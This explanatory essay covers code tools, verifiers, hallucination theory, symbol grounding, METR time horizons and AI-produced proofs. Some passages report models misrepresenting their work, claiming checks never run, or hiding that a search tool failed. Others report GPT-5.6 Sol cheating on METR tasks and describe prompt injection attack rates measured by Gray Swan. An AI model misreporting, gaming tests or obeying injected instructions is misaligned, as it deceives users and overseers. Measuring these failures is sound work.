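Lin and Xu tested the effect of running code on mathematics problems with Qwen3-8B. They used reinforcement learning on 10,000 problems to train a version that could run Python, and compared it with a version that could only write text. Omni-MATH-512 contains the 512 hardest problems from a larger collection that a program can grade reliably.

| Test | Text only, 1 attempt | With Python, 1 attempt | Text only, 256 attempts | With Python, 256 attempts |
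|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

With 256 attempts per problem (Pass@256), the model with Python and the text-only model differ by only two problems on the 2024 AIME and three on the 2025 AIME. Omni-MATH-512 gives better evidence. On it, the model with Python solved about 79 problems that the text-only model never solved, and failed on about 9 that the text-only model solved.

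Some of the gap may come from training rather than the tool, since Lin and Xu label the model with Python as trained by reinforcement learning and the other simply as Qwen3-8B. They cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning on text made a model more accurate with one attempt, but less accurate than the same model without that training when both had many attempts. If that pattern holds here, training alone is unlikely to explain the lead at 256 attempts.

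Lin and Xu tested whether a Python interpreter does more for a model than a calculator would, since a calculator would help most on problems that reduce to a known algorithm. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each Omni-MATH problem from 1 (abstract, not solvable by computation) to 5 (a textbook algorithm solves it). Python helped most on the problems with the highest ratings, but on those rated 2.5 or lower, the model with Python still led the model without it by about nine points at 256 attempts. Lin and Xu attribute this partly to exploration, in which the model tests a guess on examples before trying to prove it.

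*Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that code execution raised Pass@k and shortened the reasoning. The reasoning typically began with a brief outline of the whole solution, followed by the program.

Lin and Xu's model tended to reason at length and run code only near the end, so they changed the training to favour early code calls. The first call then came about 1,000 tokens into the answer instead of about 4,000, and the average number of calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy on the 2025 AIME stayed the same.

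### Outside checks and a model's own review

When GPT-4 reviewed its school mathematics answers without outside help, it spoiled more correct answers than it repaired wrong ones. A verifier can prevent most of that damage. Suppose a model writes a correct program 60% of the time. Unit tests, which run a program and compare its output with the expected one, never fail a correct program and catch 80% of the wrong ones. If a new attempt after a failed test succeeds 30% of the time, accuracy rises to

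$$0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 = 69.6\%$$

A model that reviewed its own work, and was just as good at repairing errors but had a 10% chance of breaking a correct program, would reach 63.6% accuracy. The gap between testing and self-review grows with the model's initial accuracy. Starting from 95%, the tests raise accuracy to 96.2%, while self-review lowers it to 86.7%.

Lin and Xu describe verifiers as a cheap way to cut off wrong lines of reasoning. This works only for the steps that the model submits to a check, as one of their own examples illustrates. The problem concerns two cubic equations built from the same four positive numbers:

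$$pz^3 + 2qz^2 + 2rz + s = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad qz^3 + 2pz^2 + 2sz + r = 0$$

The goal is to find the largest λ such that, for any four numbers, at least one equation has a solution whose imaginary part is at least λ times its real part, ignoring signs.

The model set all four numbers to 1, which gives a ratio of √3, so λ cannot be larger. It then used Python to solve an equation for three other sets of numbers, and all three gave larger ratios, which suggested that √3 was the smallest possible ratio. It wrote a proof that every non-real solution of such an equation has a ratio above √3, and answered √3.

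The model's answer is right, but its proof is wrong. With p = 1, q = 1.5, r = 2 and s = 2, the first equation becomes z³ + 3z² + 4z + 2 = 0. Its non-real solutions are −1 + i and −1 − i, with a ratio of 1. The model treated a term as positive, but that term is negative whenever the real part of the solution is negative. A valid proof has to combine the two equations, because either equation alone can have solutions with a small ratio. Another call to the interpreter could have exposed the mistake, but the model didn't make one. A grader that compares only final answers would accept the solution.

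A check is reliable only if it tests for the right thing. If a model misreads a task and writes both the program and its tests, the program may pass even though both are wrong. A proof checker rejects invalid steps, but it doesn't check that the theorem is the one the user intended.

In some fields, there is no easy way to check a model's answers. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 tends to make mistakes in biology that take significant expertise to catch. A code interpreter can check the calculations in such work, but not the judgement behind an experiment.

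### Searching for facts

Engineers use "grounding" to mean tying a model's output to outside information, such as documents, databases or measurements. Philosophers use the same word when asking how words come to have meaning.

The argument for grounding in the engineers' sense resembles the oracle argument. If a document contains an eight-digit reference number that was not in the model's training data, the model has one chance in 100 million of guessing it, but a search returns it in one call. Lin and Xu note that this holds even when a search engine returns different results on different days. Searches and instrument readings therefore answer part of LeCun's complaint about missing knowledge, because they can supply the facts of a particular situation. They do not supply the general sense of how objects behave that he says infants acquire by watching.

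Finding a document does not guarantee a correct reply. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart that accompanied GPT-5 in 2025, gives error rates for four models that could all search the web:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5, main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
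| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

At these rates, the thinking version of GPT-5 made roughly one incorrect claim in every three responses, and o3 made about one per response. Most of GPT-5's errors were minor, since fewer than one response in twenty contained a major one. All four models had search, so the differences come from how they used it and what they wrote without it. The chart does not show how much search helped, because it has no figures for the same models without search.

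Benchmarks can understate how often models hallucinate in real conversations. On three public tests of factual writing, again with search on, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* reports rates between 0.6% and 5.7% for five models. These included o3, whose rate on these tests was therefore at most 5.7%, less than half its rate in real conversations.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on conversations that users had flagged for factual mistakes. The improvement was largest when the models had little time to reason. Because OpenAI used only flagged conversations, the test compares the models but does not measure how often users encounter errors. OpenAI does not say whether the models could search during the test, so it is unclear whether the improvement came from better knowledge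 or better use of documents.

### When outside information fails to help

A model may write as if a tool had worked when it had not. In one test, OpenAI gives the model a task that would normally require a search, makes the search tool unavailable, and measures how often the final message fails to mention this. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. On coding tasks chosen to invite dishonest reports, such as claiming to have run a check it never ran, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI left out the instructions that discourage such reports in its products, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

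Sources can also be wrong or hostile. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, hoping a model will follow them. The attack is possible because the tool's output enters the same text as the user's request, and the model has to rely on markers and training to tell which to obey. Gray Swan, a security company, tried 1,810 such attacks on models that were writing code, using tools or operating a computer. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

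Language models sometimes contradict correct information in the prompt. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. One reason is that the model receives tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter in its chain of thought and correctly counted one. A one-line program would have helped DeepSeek-V3, though a search would not have.

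### Hallucination as a statistical error

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a model. Adam Kalai and his co-authors argue that hallucinations come from what training optimizes and from how developers score models. Neither cause depends on generating text one token at a time.

The argument compares writing true statements with recognising them. Suppose that the training text contains only valid statements, and that someone uses the model to sort valid statements from plausible errors. They accept a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Half of the test statements are valid ones, drawn in proportion to how often they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random.

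Suppose the device wrongly accepts a share s of the errors. Each of these has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model produces errors at least a share s of the time. Suppose it also wrongly rejects valid statements that make up a share r of the training text. If the model gives low-probability statements about as much total probability as they have in the training text, it must put about r on statements below the threshold. Valid statements below the threshold can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, so the rest falls on further errors. Since the device is wrong on a share (s + r)/2 of the test material,

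$$\text{error rate of the model} \ge 2 \times \text{error rate of the device} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The number δ measures how far the model's total probability for the accepted statements is from their true share. Ordinary training on text pushes δ towards zero, because shifting the model's probabilities to match that share would improve the training objective.

The bound matters for facts like birthdays, which follow no pattern that would let a model infer a date it has not seen. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate on such facts is then at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 of 100 mentions of birthdays concern people who appear nowhere else, the chance that the next mention concerns someone new is about 20%, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. A model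 that has just finished this training, and that imitates text well enough to answer such questions instead of declining, should therefore get at least about a fifth of them wrong.

The proof by Kalai and colleagues uses only the probability of a whole statement and applies equally to a diffusion language model. They compare the "autocomplete" description of language models to the fact that people also speak one word at a time, and give it no statistical importance. But they add the qualification "ignoring computation", so their proof sets aside the kind of limit that Lin, Jaech and colleagues established, where predicting the next token takes more computation than a model has. Kalai and colleagues list hard computations, such as decrypting a message, as a separate source of errors, and accept that a particular architecture can introduce further errors.

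*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives an example of how next-word prediction can contribute to mistakes. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s, predicts each word from the two before it. After both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", those two words are "out of", so the model cannot tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. Over the two sentences it must be wrong at least half the time. The paper shows that next-word prediction is not necessary for invented birthdays, but does not rule it out as a contributor to other mistakes.

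Token-by-token generation does not make hallucination unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that answered from a database, used a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Such a system would imitate human text badly, which is why ordinary training does not produce it.

Later training could teach a model to admit uncertainty, but most tests penalize this. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a model that is 30% sure gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining to answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined score answers as simply right or wrong. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a 90% threshold, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing at 30% confidence loses six points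 on average, while answering at 95% confidence gains half a point.

The same incentive remains when the model can search, because a guess still scores better than admitting ignorance if the search finds nothing useful. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 surprisingly often sounded certain of answers it was unsure of, which fits this explanation. The model had some signal of its own uncertainty that its text did not reflect. This does not prove that scoring caused the overconfidence, since human raters or the style of the training text could also favour confident answers. To separate these causes, a laboratory would have to train the same model under both scoring rules.

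### Symbol grounding

Kalai developed the birthday argument from earlier work with Santosh Vempala. *Innovation* (2026), a later paper on that work, points out that its framework has no semantic notion of truth. The framework defines a fact as any statement that the source of the documents could produce. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement absent from Wikipedia therefore counts as a hallucination. This definition makes the theorems possible, but it doesn't address how a statement relates to the world.

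In 1990, Stevan Harnad gave the name "symbol grounding problem" to the question of how symbols get their meaning. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more Chinese words, and the learner never finds out what any of them refers to. Harnad concluded that a system that only manipulates symbols is in the same position, and that some symbols must connect to the world through the senses.

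Harnad's own account partly answers his objection, because it requires only some words to be connected directly to the world. A learner who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes". A model that also trains on images, or that reads instruments, might therefore ground a few words directly and many others through them. Harnad's followers could object that a thermometer's reading reaches a language model as another string of symbols. Someone in a distant control room also learns the temperature from a number on a screen, but that person has felt heat. The dispute is about whether understanding the number requires such experience.

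Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the grounding problem to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns of their messages, and eventually cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It can keep up small talk, but when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to build a weapon from sticks, it cannot give a useful answer. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate, and argue that a system that learns only from the form of language cannot learn meaning.

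Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that the meaning of a concept may lie largely in its relations to other concepts rather than in a link to an object. If so, researchers cannot determine whether a model has meanings from its training data or training objective, and have to examine how its internal states relate to each other. The two sides disagree about what meaning is, so a better benchmark score would not settle the dispute.

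Tools are more relevant to another of Bender and Koller's examples, a model trained on Java code without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs. They argue that such a model could not be expected to run a program correctly. A model with an interpreter does receive the outputs and can compare them with what it expected. This connects its code to something outside text, though it may not do the same for words such as "zebra".

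### What tools leave to the model

A tool can make up for missing facts or inexact computation only if the model calls it, gives it the right input and uses the result. In the polygon problem, the model had to find the equation before the interpreter could count anything. In the cubic equations problem, the interpreter returned correct solutions, but the model drew a false general conclusion from them.

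Tools also change what a model can revise. Lin and Xu note that a tool can give a model memory outside its text, such as a file that it reads and rewrites. The model can replace a wrong paragraph or a faulty function in the file, leaving only the new version. Such a file resembles the tape of a Turing machine more closely than a chain of thought does. But the calls that wrote and replaced the old version stay in the model's own text, along with every search result it has received. A false document or a hostile instruction therefore continues to influence later tokens until the software around the model removes it.

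## What deployed systems show

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex combine the parts that the experiments above changed one at a time. A network writes a chain of thought and calls tools, while the software around it, called a scaffold or harness, manages the run and determines when it ends. Tests of these agents measure how far the whole system gets on long tasks, but not how much each part contributes.

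### What companies ship

Long reasoning is now standard, and companies usually let customers set how much the model does. Running several agents at once is also common. OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often in concurrent sessions, while people still decide which ideas to pursue. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of computation a day this way. Concurrent sessions can be different jobs or repeated attempts at the same one, and only repeated attempts raise the chance that at least one is correct.

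Companies offer diffusion models, such as Mercury 2 and DiffusionGemma, mainly for speed.

Google describes Gemma 4 as autoregressive. OpenAI and Anthropic publish much less about the design of their strongest models. These models probably also write token by token, as nearly all large language models do, but this is an inference.

### How long a task an agent can finish

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in much less than two hours, partly because it often writes a program in one go where a person would build it in stages.

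According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks, which come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An agent then attempts each task six times, with tools and a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers look for runs that passed the test by cheating. METR counts every run separately, so the horizon measures single attempts, without voting or picking the best answer.

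METR then fits a curve for the probability of success on a task that takes a person t hours:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. METR also reports an 80% horizon. It does not report a 99% horizon, because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

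METR puts the time horizon of GPT-5 at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

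These figures are uncertain, especially the long ones. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the older set of tasks had few long ones, and that METR had often estimated how long those take people without timing anyone. Only 5 of the older set's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable on that set. Faisal reports that most human times in the new set are also estimates.

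Cheating can affect time-horizon estimates even more than the shortage of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR could not settle on a figure for its horizon. Metavert gives the horizon as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and over 270 hours if they count as successes.

The rate of growth is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical experts.

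Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

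### Horizons and accumulating errors

LeCun's argument makes a prediction about these curves. If an agent fails at a constant rate as the work goes on and can never repair a mistake, its chance of success halves with every additional horizon's worth of work:

$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

The formula can fit any single horizon if the failure rate is low enough. The last column of this table gives the rate it would need, as the chance of failing in each hour's worth of human work.

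| Model | 50% horizon | Implied chance of failure per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra (newer tasks) | about 40 hours | 1.7% |

Long horizons are therefore consistent with the formula, but they show that the failure rate is not fixed. It would have had to fall by a factor of about 15 between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

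METR's results for GPT-5 test the formula more directly. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had the same failure rate per minute on every task, it would succeed 63% of the time on a 90-minute task and 40% of the time on a three-hour task. The chance of all six runs of a task ending the same way would then be at most 7%, but METR found that this happened on about two thirds of the tasks.

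A single failure rate cannot produce this pattern. Some tasks of a given length are well within the agent's ability, while others contain an obstacle it nearly always fails on, much as o4-mini failed on the same few moves of Checkers Jumping. Errors may still accumulate within a task, at a rate that varies between tasks. The horizon then mostly measures how many tasks of each length contain such an obstacle.

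The tasks also give agents chances to recover from mistakes. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. An agent that finishes such a task has corrected its own work, which the formula rules out. Success rates alone do not measure how often agents do this.

### Tasks that no program can mark

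METR's original tasks have clear goals that a program can check. An agent can often run a similar check itself while it works, and developers can use such checks to reward correct results in reinforcement learning. Both are harder to do when success is a matter of judgement.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two judgement tasks from the November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 came close to the required standard on the design task, whereas every model a year earlier had fallen clearly short. There were too few such tasks to show much about how quickly models are improving.

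Companies' records of their own work support the same conclusion. Udinmwen reports OpenAI figures showing that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex programming tasks for the software that runs trained models. The kind of task appears to matter as much as its length, although the programming tasks may also have been longer.

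Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task that agents inside these companies complete 80% of the time. Faisal gives the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Naam derived those estimates from the models' scores on a general index of AI ability, not from METR's own measurements of the same models.

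The internal figures also conflict with a constant failure rate. At a constant rate, an agent that completes 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours would complete 80% of tasks lasting between about 35 and 70 minutes. Naam's figure is 16 minutes, so these agents fail on short tasks more often than error accumulation alone would explain. Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks may have been impossible for anyone. If 15% were impossible, an agent would need to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

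The research institute Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch's index of AI ability.

None of this isolates token-by-token writing as the cause, because the same models do well on checkable tasks and badly on judgement tasks while writing the same way on both. Commitment to earlier text could plausibly do more harm when no test reveals the mistake, since GPT-4 changed correct answers to wrong ones when it reviewed them without outside help. But a lack of suitable training would produce the same gap, and these results do not distinguish the two explanations.

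### A proof on the third day

Mathematical research is long, difficult work whose results a program can check. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that its research system had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since the late 2000s. The conjecture implies that when a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question about a random string of bits, it cannot do so with exponentially fewer looks at the string than an ordinary computer needs.

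After T looks, the probability that the quantum computer answers yes is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T, whose value always lies between 0 and 1. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives a small example:

$$f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3$$

Flipping bit 4 always changes the value by 0.5, and flipping bit 3 changes it by 0.1. Flipping bit 1 changes it by 0.2, but only when bit 2 is 1. An ordinary computer predicting the value should therefore read bit 4 first, then keep reading the most influential remaining bit until the rest hardly matter. The conjecture states that every such polynomial that varies enough has an influential bit, however long the string is. If the conjecture is true, the ordinary computer always has a useful bit to read, and on most strings it needs at most polynomially more looks than the quantum computer.

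The known parts of PSI's system were a non-public Anthropic model, PSI's own research software, and Lean, a proof checker that verifies every step. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, calls the model an internal Claude model. The research software ran several instances of it on the company's computers. The system completed a proof on the third day of the run, and Lean accepted it. PSI then set the system to work on related problems. While working on them, it improved the result twice, and Lean accepted the final version.

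A proof that Lean accepts contains no invalid steps, however many the model wrote along the way. LeCun's formula gives the chance that one continuous text contains no errors, but a model working with a checker can make errors and try again. Suppose a proof has 2,000 steps and the model gets each one wrong 1% of the time. Attempts at the whole proof would succeed about once in 540 million tries. If the proof is instead split into 100 lemmas of 20 steps each, and the checker tests each lemma separately, each attempt at a lemma passes 82% of the time, so the model needs about 122 attempts in total.

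This arithmetic assumes that someone has already divided the proof into the right lemmas, which is often the hard part of research. MAKER's million moves in the Tower of Hanoi were already divided into steps, but nobody had a plan for this proof, though PSI's system had earlier mathematics to build on, including ideas from Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang and from David Reimer. Four researchers, who had proved a special case in August, have since read the full proof and written an explanation for other experts.

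OpenAI's results from October are a less clear-cut example. Aaronson (2026), in *Shtetl-Optimized*, describes the release of 372 results on a single day, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Lean had checked this proof and some of the others, but almost nobody had yet understood any of them. Aaronson's wife Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, could not read the paper without AI help. She asked OpenAI's Astra model what one of the paper's central constructions achieved, and it assembled the answer from claims scattered throughout the text.

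A proof checker will accept a badly organised proof as long as every step is valid. The checked results are therefore strong evidence that these systems can carry out long chains of correct reasoning, but weaker evidence that they can write a long text that is coherent to a reader. Critics of left-to-right writing care about both abilities. Outlining the paper first or rewriting it afterwards might have fixed the exposition, but Lean checks only whether the proof is valid, so a system can pass without doing either.

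### Which part made the difference

If the Anthropic model writes token by token, PSI's proof is enough to show that a system combining token-by-token generation with a checker can produce original research-level mathematics. More successes like this would not show whether a model that could overwrite its text would have found the proof sooner or with less computation.

Answering that question would require systems that differ in only one respect, but a new model usually differs from the last in its size, its training data and its reinforcement learning. METR also chooses a suitable scaffold for each model before it measures the horizon, so part of the growth in horizons may come from better software around the network. Aaronson writes that he does not know what role PSI's software played in the proof compared with the model it ran.

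*ExeWorldBench* comes closest to such a comparison, since it tested GPT-6 Astra with different scaffolds while keeping the network the same. A matching test of left-to-right writing would keep the tools, checker and computing budget the same and replace the network with a diffusion model of equal size and training. DiffusionGemma and its parent allow part of this comparison, but only on exam questions and short programs, and both are too small to stand in for the models that wrote the proofs.
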